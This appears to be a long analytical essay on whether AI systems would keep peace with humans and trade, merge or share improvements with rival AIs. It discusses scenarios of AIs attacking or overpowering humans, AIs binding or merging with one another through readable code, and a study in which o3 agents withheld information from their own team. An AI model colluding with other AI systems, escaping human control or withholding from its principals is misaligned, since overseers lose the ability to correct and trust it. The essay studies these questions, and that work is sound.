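Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary bargains between humans and AIs, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, rather than a contract not to attack each other. A court can enforce ordinary bargains because the legal system survives when one is broken. But if either side broke a contract not to attack and won, there would be no court left to enforce it.

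Each bargain is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 but ends the game. If neither side attacks, trade can continue, and after 1,667 bargains each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter how much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker might well keep its earlier profits. If so, only future trade could deter it, and at least 1,667 bargains would always have to remain.

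If the parties discount the future too heavily, no number of rounds of trade is enough to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and are too optimistic in writing that including it would generally just mean more rounds. Trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the value of the next round relative to this one, and this is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Parties that trade once a day have to value next year at about 80 percent of this year or more, which many agents might, but parties that trade once a year have to value it at more than 99.94 percent. Peace therefore depends on how much the parties gain from trade in a year compared with what they could seize.

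Even with enough trade, peace isn't guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein point out that the new game is a "stag hunt", in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will cooperate and to attack if the other will attack. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 in total to each side, trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side attacks at once is below about 9 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them. Humans would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which would be some evidence that they mean to cooperate.

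Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities as evidence that trade reduces violence between people who disagree deeply. Cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today, though they may have been more tolerant to begin with. In a randomized experiment that avoids this problem, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings concern people, who may come to like or understand those they trade with, whereas peace in the model comes only from the expected profits.

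### Objections to the model

Filan's main objection was that AIs may keep getting stronger. If both sides can see that the AIs will one day be able to take everything, humans have a reason to strike first, and the AIs have a reason to strike before they do. He recalled an argument, which he believed was John von Neumann's, that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do so today.

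In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein also treats shifts in power as a major cause of war. Suppose humans and AIs are dividing 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20. Each side now has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from fighting. Next year the AIs' chance of winning will be 90 percent, so they could expect 72 from a war and would not accept less. That would leave humans with at most 28, so humans prefer to fight now. Both sides would be better off if the AIs could promise humans 45 next year, but by then the AIs would have the power and a reason to break the promise. This commitment problem could arise just as easily between two rival AIs that are improving at different speeds.

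Salib told Filan that people should be "medium worried" about this. He accepted that a war both sides can foresee is likely to start early, but he thought great strength alone doesn't lead to war. He said the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead because war is costly and trade keeps bringing benefits.

For that reply to work, the weaker side must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage may ensure this for a long time. They imagine an AI that wants above all to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips. It might hire humans to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, to save its chips for the search. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need to stay alive, it might do better to take their supply. Salib also accepted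 that wages might fall below what a person needs to live on, and that explaining a task to a human might cost more than the work is worth.

The rights might also make AIs more dangerous by letting them buy weapons or enough computing power to outgrow human control. Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. An AI that broke the rules could lose money or be barred from certain kinds of business, penalties that would not affect a system without property or legal standing. One proposed duty would forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein also advise against any right to self-improvement, because a sudden gain in power could destroy the incentives that keep the peace. Their scheme therefore supports trade in goods and services between agents with different goals, but it would restrict the self-improvement that a collective takeoff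 requires.

Another objection is that law makes little difference when the stakes are high. Realist scholars of international relations hold that states obey international law only when it suits them. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, judges and police operate under domestic law, which does affect what they do. They add that even a law that can't change incentives may help each side see that the other intends to cooperate. This reply is weaker for rival AIs in hostile countries, which may have no court in common.

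Contract law might work better between two AIs in the same country than between AIs and humans, because a human court can be neutral when neither side is human. The court would still have to be able to find out who broke the agreement and make the loser pay. If AIs became too powerful for any court to do this, they would need another way to make their promises binding, such as letting each other read their code.

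## Could AI systems bind themselves, or merge their goals by agreement?

People have to guess at each other's intentions, but an AI system could hand a decision over to a program that the other party can read. Two systems could go further and build a successor that pursues both of their goals. Either method might work without a court, and neither requires the systems to start with the same goals.

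### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B face the earlier prisoner's dilemma over sharing their discoveries, but only once. Each writes a program to choose for it, and each program receives the other's code before deciding. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave a very short program that makes cooperation stable in this game. The program shares if the other program is identical to it and withholds otherwise.

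If A and B both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, the texts differ, A's program withholds, and B gets at most 1. So neither A nor B can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called a set of programs with this property a program equilibrium. As with repeated dealings, this holds whatever A and B want the payoffs for.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always withhold are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others did their worst to it. In this game that minimum is 1. A and B could submit programs under which B always shares and A shares only half the time.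 A would then average 4 (halfway between 3 and 5) and B would average 1.5 (halfway between 3 and 0). B would still do better by accepting this deal than by deviating and getting 1. Since programs can enforce many different deals, A and B first have to agree on one.

The main weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that it cooperates only with exact copies. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld said in Filan's 2026 interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space in one of the programs would make both withhold. Developers who can talk beforehand can agree to use the same code, but those who build their systems years apart may not get the chance. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compared a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Looser tests are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled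 a tournament, around 2014, in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thought the winning program had contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will share with it. FairBot shares if it finds a proof and withholds otherwise. No program can exploit it as long as the axioms it uses, the standard ones for whole-number arithmetic, prove only true statements.

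When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other before it will share, so it might seem that neither ever will. In fact both share, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It holds that if the axioms prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", they also prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both programs share.
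2. A's program could then find a proof that B's program shares, so A's program would share. B's program would share for the same reason.
3. So if there is a proof that both share, then both do share. This follows from how the two programs work, so the axioms can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove that both programs share. Each program finds a proof of this, and both share.

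The two FairBots can use different programming languages and even somewhat different axioms. A practical version has to stop searching for a proof at some point, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the result to programs with limited computing power. Duclaux and colleagues have since written the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

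FairBot also shares with a program that always shares, which earns it 3 when it could have earned 5 by withholding. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before it shares, also requires a proof that the other program would withhold from a program that always withholds. PrudentBot shares with itself and with FairBot, but withholds from programs that always share.

### Cooperation by simulation

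Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that when the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will do. But it is still possible to run the network and see what it does.

If two programs each ran the other before deciding, they would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that shares with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. If ε is 0.1, each level of the simulation has a one-in-ten chance of sharing without running the other program, so the chain stops after ten levels on average. Every level above copies that choice, so both programs share.

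If B submits a program that always withholds, A's program copies it nine times in ten and shares the tenth time. B then expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, sharing only some of the time never gets B more than 3 either, as long as ε is at most one-third.

Oesterheld compared the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Simulated meetings replace future ones, so A and B can cooperate even if they never deal with each other again. But B's program must not be able to tell a simulation from the actual game, or it could share in the simulation and then withhold in the real one.

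The table shows what the program on the left gets against four opponents, with ε = 0.1 for the simulating program.

| | Always shares | Always withholds | Copy of itself | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always withholds** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Tennenholtz's program** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Simulating program** | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

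In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld proved that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot and, if ε is small enough, with a slightly modified PrudentBot. Programs could therefore cooperate even if their developers had never spoken to each other and had chosen quite different methods.

Simulation is harder in larger groups. With three parties, each simulation has to run two others, each of which runs two more, so the number of simulations grows without end. Cooper and colleagues fixed this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which lets them stop at the same depth. They also proved that without shared randomness, programs of this kind can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

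### What the systems would have to see

All of these results assume that each party can inspect or run the code that will make the other's choice, and that nothing can override that code afterwards. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a 2023 forum post, likens AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. Its author thought this would require much better methods for interpreting neural networks.

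A system that nobody can interpret might still delegate a decision to a short program that anybody can read. Oesterheld gave the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to give to other charities. But the other charities would have to check that the published code actually controls the money. If A agrees to share a discovery, a program can bind A to send B a file, but B also needs to know that the file contains the discovery and not a worthless imitation.

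Partial information may still help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues modeled programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the other program might be, as when a developer can query a rival's model but can't see inside it. If the programs have no information about each other, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation could be stable and how much emerged when successful programs spread at the expense of others.

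In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only one number, which measures how similarly the two programs make decisions. The number doesn't measure whether their owners want the same things, so two copies of the same model could work for rivals and still infer that they will probably make the same choice.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs of this sort. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Current models are much stronger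 programmers, so reading short programs is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. They told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to maximize it without deceiving anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped. The deceivers didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread, both the honest type and the deceptive type were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximizers took over.

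This is only weak evidence for cooperation through code. Each program played ten moves at a time and the agents met repeatedly, so ordinary reciprocity could explain much of what happened. The programs also examined their opponent's code most in the first round and relied on it much less later. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which transparent agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate.

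### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?* (July 2008), written a few months before the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared AIs to companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with information the other side hides. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company still has to manage employees who have their own aims. Two AIs could avoid both kinds of problem by building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own.

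Dai thought this would also be easier to verify. A and B could watch the new system being built, whereas it is hard to prove what code an existing system is running. If so, Dai wrote, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a "singleton", a single agent in charge of everything. AIs that couldn't merge but could modify themselves might all adopt one combined goal, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. That process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them.

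A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports the weighted average. Suppose that A, B and their successor all rank gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities, and that the successor prefers whatever both A and B prefer. Then the successor's utility must be a weighted sum of A's and B's, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

To see what the weights do, take the forest and telescope systems that both need the same 100 square kilometers. Suppose each now values land at the square root of its area, so that each extra square kilometer matters a little less than the one before. If the forest goal has weight *w* and forests get *x* square kilometers, the merged system chooses *x* to maximize

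*w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√(100 − *x*)

The best division splits the land between forests and telescopes in the ratio *w*² to (1 − *w*)², where *w* is the weight on forests. Equal weights give them 50 each, and a weight of two-thirds on forests gives 80 to forests and 20 to telescopes.

The weights depend on bargaining power, which depends on what each system could get without a deal. A fight would again leave the winner with 60 square kilometers. If the odds are even, the two systems are in the same position and equal weights are the obvious choice. Suppose instead that the forest system would win four times in five. Fighting is then worth 0.8 × √60, or about 6.2, to the forest system and 0.2 × √60, or about 1.5, to the telescope system. The forest system would refuse anything under about 38 square kilometers, while the telescope system would accept as little as 2.4.

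That leaves a wide range of possible deals. John Nash's bargaining rule picks the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the no-deal outcome. Here it gives about 72 square kilometers to forests and 28 to telescopes, which corresponds to weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. Other rules would give other weights, so the systems might argue about which rule to use instead of how to divide the land.

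Weighted sums can also give extreme results. If each system valued every square kilometer equally, the merged system would give all the land to whichever goal had the larger weight. With equal weights, every division of the land would score the same, so the two systems would have to write a division into the agreement or use a lottery.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Dai's message allowed for different beliefs by averaging them the same way as the goals, but both parties can do better.

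Suppose the forest system is 90 percent sure that a certain comet contains water, and the telescope system is 90 percent sure that it doesn't. The comet has no effect on the land. With equal weights and averaged beliefs, the merged system would divide the land evenly whether or not the comet contained water, and each party would get a value of √50, or about 7.1. Suppose they instead agree that the forest goal will have a weight of 0.9 and the telescope goal 0.1 if there is water, with the weights reversed if there is none. The favored party then gets about 99 square kilometers and the other about 1. Each party is 90 percent sure that it will be the favored one, so each expects a value of about 9.1. Both prefer this agreement to fixed weights, although they can't both be right about the comet.

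Andrew Critch proved a general version of this, as did Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell in later work on "negotiable reinforcement learning". If the merged system follows a plan that no other plan would improve on for both parties, each judging by its own beliefs, then the weight it gives each party's goal must change as it observes the world. Each weight is proportional to the party's original weight multiplied by the probability of the system's observations under that party's beliefs.

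The effect compounds quickly. If A gave each of 50 events a 60 percent chance, B gave each 50 percent, and all 50 happen, A's weight relative to B's grows about 9,000-fold and B's goal has almost no influence. B would have accepted these terms because it expected to win. A and B could reduce the problem by pooling their evidence before they merge, but either might give away information that it could have sold.

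### Would coordination be cheap?

Dai later argued more generally that AIs would probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. Dai reasoned that developers can explore a far wider range of minds than evolution did, and that some of those minds should be much better at coordinating. Dai expected developers or competition to favor these minds because coordinating well is a competitive advantage. If such AIs could merge, they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai made this point in reply to Hanson's hope that robots would respect human property because the same laws protected them from each other.

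Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination. He said that coordination depends on many factors besides values, and that agents may coordinate poorly even if their values match perfectly. For example, two rescue teams that both want only to find a lost hiker can still waste a day searching the same valley. Dai answered that most of the difficulty people have in coordinating does come from different values, as when employees shirk or managers try to enlarge their own departments. Both points can be true, because a merger would remove conflicts of interest, but the merged system would still have to get the right information to the right place.

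Another objection is that AIs may have no explicit goals to merge. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that a system can be highly capable without pursuing an explicit goal. Similarly, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, saying that they could merge them is not much better than saying that humans could. Dai answered that two AIs might find the parts of their networks that represent what they want and build a system that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some designs made this impossible, designs that allowed it might outcompete them. Nobody has shown that the goals of a capable system can be merged this way, so Dai's argument describes a possible future technology.

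Some promises might also be easier for software to break. A person who cheats has one body, which the police can find, but a program may be able to copy itself to another country. This is more of a problem for agreements between separate systems than for a full merger in which the original systems hand over everything and shut down.

Even a system that never cooperates might have reason to change. In the table above, a party that switched from always withholding to PrudentBot would do no worse against any opponent, and would gain 2 against FairBot or another PrudentBot. If making itself readable lowered its payoff by 0.1, the switch would be worthwhile as long as the chance of meeting one of those two programs was above 5 percent. A selfish system could therefore make itself a reliable partner without coming to care about anyone else. But it would have to be able to modify itself in a way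 that others can check, and the loss from being readable could be much larger if its code contained valuable secrets.

### How long could a merger last?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (*AGI and Lock-in*, 2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Digital error correction could preserve a description of the goal without loss, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents. They are less sure that a system would keep following the goal, because humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits and intuitions that new experiences can change, and AGI systems might store theirs the same way.

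They suggest several safeguards. Before an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and ask it what to do. It could also have many copies with slightly different experiences vote. If each of eleven copies independently has a 10 percent chance of having drifted, a majority will have drifted only about once in 3,400 cases. Voting doesn't help if the same experience changes all the copies in the same way. In that case, the institution could keep its AIs away from whatever changed them, at the extreme by banning some kinds of philosophy.

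Preserved copies might also let systems without explicit goals merge. The new institution could keep an original copy of each party and consult both under an agreed voting rule, which would be more like a constitution than a weighted sum of goals.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that developers have learned to give AIs the goals they intend, and they argue only that such stability is feasible. They also assume that an institution meant to last millions of years is set up by agreement among a large majority of the world's economic and military powers, who give it the means to defend itself. A merger of two systems among thousands would have no such protection. A stronger rival could take everything from the merged system even if it kept its goal perfectly. A treaty between systems that stay separate is even more fragile, because one of them may later become strong enough to break it.

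Systems can therefore come to share goals through an agreement, even if they didn't share them before. But a merger can't benefit both parties if their goals are strictly opposed, like those of the two systems that cared only about the water level in a lake. Any weighted sum of their goals is one party's goal with a smaller weight, or zero if the weights are equal. The parties need compatible goals to have a reason to merge, and they also need a way to verify the result.

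Two systems that merge no longer have to decide whether to share improvements, because the merged system owns everything either of them had discovered. The choice is harder for systems that stay separate, because A may have to show B its code to prove that it will keep a bargain, and that code may contain the discovery A hoped to sell.

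## Would rivals share the improvements themselves?

A collective takeoff depends on AI systems sharing their improvements. Sharing can fail because an improvement doesn't work in a system with a different design, or because its owner prefers to keep it secret, and goals affect only the owner's choice.

### Could one AI use what another has learned?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in December 2008, Yudkowsky started from the AI programs of the time. A chess program could use a database of recorded games, but nobody sold "cognitive content", meaning what a system had already learned from such data, so each new program did its own learning. Yudkowsky thought the main barrier was the variety of designs, but he expected sharing to be hard even between two AIs running the same code. If both saw an apple for the first time and formed separate concepts of it, whatever they later learned about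 apples would be "effectively written in a different language". He thought changes to source code would be hard to trade for similar reasons.

Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. Developers might design copies of one AI to exchange what they learn, and superintelligences could probably solve the translation problem. General insights might also sell, such as a better algorithm for a task that many AIs perform. But an AI would have to understand AI theory to use such an insight, so a market in insights would need many AIs that could do AI research before any of them had taken off alone. He thought this unlikely.

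Hanson replied in a post called "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies usually start out in great variety and then converge. Early inventors, for example, built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. He thought the AI projects Yudkowsky had looked at were the work of "visionaries", who tend to choose incompatible approaches, while makers of commercial software try much harder to match standards. Groups with common standards can build on each other's improvements, so a loner who starts from scratch rarely beats them. Hanson thought that Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, might start this kind of sharing.

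### What systems exchange now

Hanson was right that AI designs would converge. Most leading language models use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so a better way of training one model is often worth trying on the others. But Cyc contributed almost nothing to this convergence. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, and language models came much closer to that approach than to the one he favored.

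Yudkowsky was partly right about the insides of these systems, and his exception for copies of one AI has held up well. When two models begin as copies of one trained model and then learn different tasks, engineers can average their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the result often keeps some of the skills of both. This rarely works with models that two developers trained separately, because corresponding weights play different roles in each model.

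But systems can learn from each other without access to each other's internals, because language models can put much of what they learn into ordinary text and code. A common form is the skill file, a set of written instructions that an agent reads before a task. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skill files on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes a shift from isolated files to shared ones that people keep up to date, although testing and security are still weak. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes a repository, SkillNet, that maps how skills relate to each other and rates them for safety, cost and ease of maintenance.

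A developer can also train a new model on a large number of another model's answers, which engineers call distillation. The two models can have quite different designs, and the other model's owner doesn't have to agree.

### Experiments with pooled improvement

Several groups of researchers have tested whether AI agents improve faster when they can use each other's work. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave automated research labs, each a team of language-model agents, an archive where they could post papers and read each other's. The labs looked for better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve a mathematics test on which it started at 70.2 percent. A single lab reached 78.2 percent after writing 40 papers when it could read its earlier ones, but stalled at about 74 percent when it couldn't. When three labs shared the archive, the best of them reached 79.8 percent.

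Most of this improvement came from the labs' memory of their own work. The three sharing labs averaged 78.7 percent, and three more labs that worked alone averaged 77.4, so reading other labs' papers added only 1.3 points. Sharing did save time, since the sharing labs reached 76.2 percent after seven papers, while a single lab needed 23. If that means seven papers from each lab, the three wrote 21 in total, so they did about as much work as the single lab but finished sooner. They also sometimes duplicated each other's experiments, and the full run cost $280, compared with $92 for one lab.

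The best prompting method from the single lab raised the average scores of five models by 2 to 6 percent. The lab had developed the method on an OpenAI model, but three of the five models came from Google and DeepSeek. Yudkowsky doubted this kind of transfer between different systems.

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, found a much larger benefit from sharing. Their agents improve by rewriting the software around a language model, such as its tools and working procedures. Without sharing, each new agent has one parent and learns only from that parent's record. With sharing, two parents at a time pool their code changes, activity logs and test results, and each produces a new agent from the pool. After both versions had produced about the same number of agents, the best agent with sharing solved 71.0 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing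 real software, compared with 56.7 percent for the best agent without sharing.

Weng and colleagues traced the difference to nine useful tools that the agents had invented. The best sharing agent had eight of them, and the best agent without sharing had five. Agents in other branches of its family had already invented the four it lacked, but had no way to pass them on. The sharing agent's improvements also carried over when the researchers replaced its language model with other GPT and Claude models.

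The agents in both experiments were working toward the same score. In *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agents at least worked for different people, with eight users in a simulated deployment giving their agents separate tasks for six days. Each night, a central program studied records of what had worked, proposed changes to a shared set of skill files, and kept a change only if it did better in a test. Scores rose in all four reported categories, for example from 22.7 to 34.6 percent in search and retrieval. *SkillClaw* compares the agents' scores only with their own scores on the first day, so it is unclear how much they would have improved by learning from their own users alone.

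A smaller test in the same paper suggests that agents can share missing instructions through text more easily than they can share reasoning ability. After one round of changes to the skill files, success at saving a report rose from 28 to 100 percent, because the agents had only lacked instructions such as where to put the file. Success at working out deadlines, which takes more reasoning, rose only from 41 to 48 percent.

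Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, rewarded each agent only for its own answers. Groups of five agents wrote and revised skill files for following complicated instructions. In some groups, an agent could copy the file that another agent had just used. Jha and colleagues compared groups that had used the same total number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads or writes). Groups that could copy scored 0.1 percentage points higher with one model and 1.0 higher with another, and neither difference was statistically significant. But copying helped one model improve sooner and reduced the number of tokens the other needed for learning by about a third.

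The agents also explored less when they could copy. Five agents working separately ended up with about five independent lines of discovery, but when they could copy, they ended up with one line with one model and about two with the other. One of the models did better when Jha and colleagues made its agents spread their copying over the whole run, because the other agents then had time to produce something worth copying.

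In a simpler game, ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. A short algorithm that decided when to copy earned more than one that never copied, but none of the three language models tested gained a clear advantage from copying. One model did worse with copying, even though 93 percent of the time the option it copied was better than any it had found itself. So the models had useful discoveries available but used them badly, though better models might use them well.

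Agents in these four experiments could not keep secrets, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents that could. Ten copies of one model each held pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks, and the researchers told all of them to maximize the group's revenue. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy. Groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still finished only 79 percent as many tasks as perfect cooperation would have allowed, and groups of OpenAI's o3 finished 17 percent.

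When a program answered every request for information automatically, the o3 groups reached 95 percent, so their main problem was withholding information. In its private notes, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the game had no market and nothing to bargain for. Paying the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result shows that an instruction to pursue a common goal may not be enough to make agents share, and that a small payment can help.

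| Experiment | What the agents were working for | Could they withhold? | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and Moor | The same score | No | About 1 point higher, and faster |
| Weng and colleagues | The same score | No | 14 points higher |
| Ma and colleagues | Different users' tasks | No | 6 to 12 points higher than on the first day |
| Jha and colleagues | Separate rewards | No | No clear gain for the same cost |
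| Yadav and colleagues | The group's revenue | Yes | Some models withheld even though sharing was free |

None of these agents lost anything when another improved. Real rivals would lose when a competitor improved, and they could also refuse to share. The best evidence about that situation comes from economics and from human competitors.

### When it pays to tell a competitor

Suppose A discovers a training method that is worth 10 to it as a secret. If A shares the method with B, competition from B reduces that value to 6. But B might build on the method and share an equally valuable idea in return, which would also be worth 6 to A because both would have it. If the probability of that is *p*, A gets 10 by keeping the secret and, on average, 6 + 6*p* by sharing it. A does at least as well by sharing if *p* is at least two-thirds.

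That is the condition for a single exchange. If the conversation can continue, B's answer may give A another new idea, again with probability *p*, and A is then back where it started. Let *V* be the value to A of having a new idea when both always share. Then

*V* = 6 + *p*(6 + *pV*)

which simplifies to *V* = 6/(1 − *p*). This is at least 10 when *p* is at least 0.4, so A can be a good deal less sure of an answer if each answer may lead to more.

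*Conversations among Competitors* (Stein, 2008) presents a model in which competitors can exchange ideas honestly because each needs the other's last idea to come up with the next one. A competitor who keeps quiet ends the conversation and loses the ideas that would have followed, so neither side needs a court to enforce the exchange.

Stein also considered what happens when B goes on to talk to C, C talks to D, and so on. Undeveloped ideas can travel a long way down the chain, but more valuable ones tend to stay within small groups. For example, using the numbers above with *p* at 0.5, B can expect to get ideas worth 6 from a conversation with C. B loses 4 by telling C one idea, the difference between 10 and 6, so B should do it. But B loses 8 by telling C a finished method that combines two such ideas, which is more than B can expect in return. AI systems in this position might share ordinary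 know-how across a whole economy and keep their best discoveries within small blocs.

So far we have assumed that A doesn't care what happens to B. The next table shows how likely an answer must be if A does care and B has the same attitude toward A.

| How A counts B's gain of 6 | Value to A of a shared idea | *p* needed for one exchange | *p* needed if the exchange can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
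| As much as its own gain | 12 | None | None |
| Not at all | 6 | 67% | 40% |
| As a loss half as large | 3 | Never enough | 70% |
| As an equal loss | 0 | Never enough | Never enough |

A shares even if it expects nothing back when it and B have the same goals, and never shares when their goals are strictly opposed. Between these extremes, how much A and B compete can matter as much as their goals. If they sold mostly to different customers, a shared idea might still be worth 9 to A. A would then share even if it cared nothing for B and thought there was just an 11 percent chance that B would share in return.

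### Selling an idea

B could also pay for the method instead of offering an idea in return. A and B get 10 in total if A keeps the method to itself and 12 if both have it, so any price between 4 and 6 leaves both better off. Even if A counted each unit of B's gain as half a unit of loss to itself, it would sell for about 4.7 or more, because a high price leaves B with little gain. But if competition were so fierce that a shared method was worth only 4 to each, sharing would reduce the total from 10 to 8, and no price would suit both.

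The economist Kenneth Arrow described the main difficulty with such sales in 1962. Buyers can't judge what an idea is worth until they hear it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents solve this for some inventions, since the inventor can publish the idea and sue anyone who copies it. They are less useful for a training method that B could use inside its own data center without A finding out.

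AI may make the problem easier. In 2024, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues proposed a market in which a buyer's AI agent reads the information on offer, decides whether it is worth the price, and forgets it if it isn't. A human expert can't forget information at will. The seller would still need proof that the agent really forgets, which brings back the problem of verifying what another party's software does.

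The buyer has to trust the seller as well. Some labs in Schmidgall and Moor's study reported results that didn't match their experiments, so people had to check the figures. Those labs had no reason to mislead each other, but a rival might sell a method with a hidden flaw. Suppose B would gain 6 from a good method and lose 60 from a sabotaged one. B should refuse even a free copy if it thinks the chance of sabotage is more than one in eleven. Tests like SkillClaw's nightly ones can reduce that risk, but only for flaws they reveal. Opposed goals can therefore prevent sharing even when the owner offers an improvement for free.

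### Rivals who shared know-how

Competing firms have sometimes shared improvements for free. In a 1983 paper on what he called "collective invention", the economic historian Robert Allen studied ironmakers in the Cleveland district of northeast England. From the 1850s to the 1870s, they learned that taller and hotter blast furnaces used less fuel. Firms told each other about the design and performance of their new furnaces, so the next firm to build one could make it a little taller or hotter. Over about two decades, furnaces grew from roughly 50 feet tall to 80 feet or more.

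Allen suggested several reasons for this openness. Secrets were expensive to keep, and the firms' owners and engineers took pride in their furnaces. Many firms also owned local ore mines, which became more valuable as the district's ironmaking improved, so an owner could gain from a competitor's better furnace without caring about the competitor.

In the 1980s, Eric von Hippel found a more selective kind of sharing among engineers at American steel minimills, small plants that mostly melt scrap. They often helped engineers at rival firms with technical problems and expected help in return. They were less willing to help people who had nothing to offer, or to reveal know-how that gave their firm an important advantage. Von Hippel argued that such trading makes sense when the know-how gives only a modest advantage and a rival could work it out independently if it had to.

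Secrets also tend to leak. In a survey of 100 American firms that Edwin Mansfield published in 1985, rivals generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. If A's secret will leak halfway through its useful life, keeping it is worth only 8, halfway between 10 and 6. A single exchange is then worthwhile if *p* is at least one-third. Hanson suggested in 2008 that farming and industry had produced fewer runaway winners than earlier great innovations mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

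### Who does the research?

If every improvement spreads to everyone, each system may prefer to wait for others to make discoveries. Similarly, in Jha and colleagues' experiment, agents that could copy pursued fewer discoveries of their own.

In 1988, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published a model of two competing firms, A and B, that do research to lower their costs. A fraction β of the benefit leaks to the other firm, so when A's research lowers its own cost by 1, it lowers B's by β. In suitable units, A's output then rises by 2 − β, and B's changes by 2β − 1.

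| Fraction that leaks | Change in A's output | Change in B's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 |

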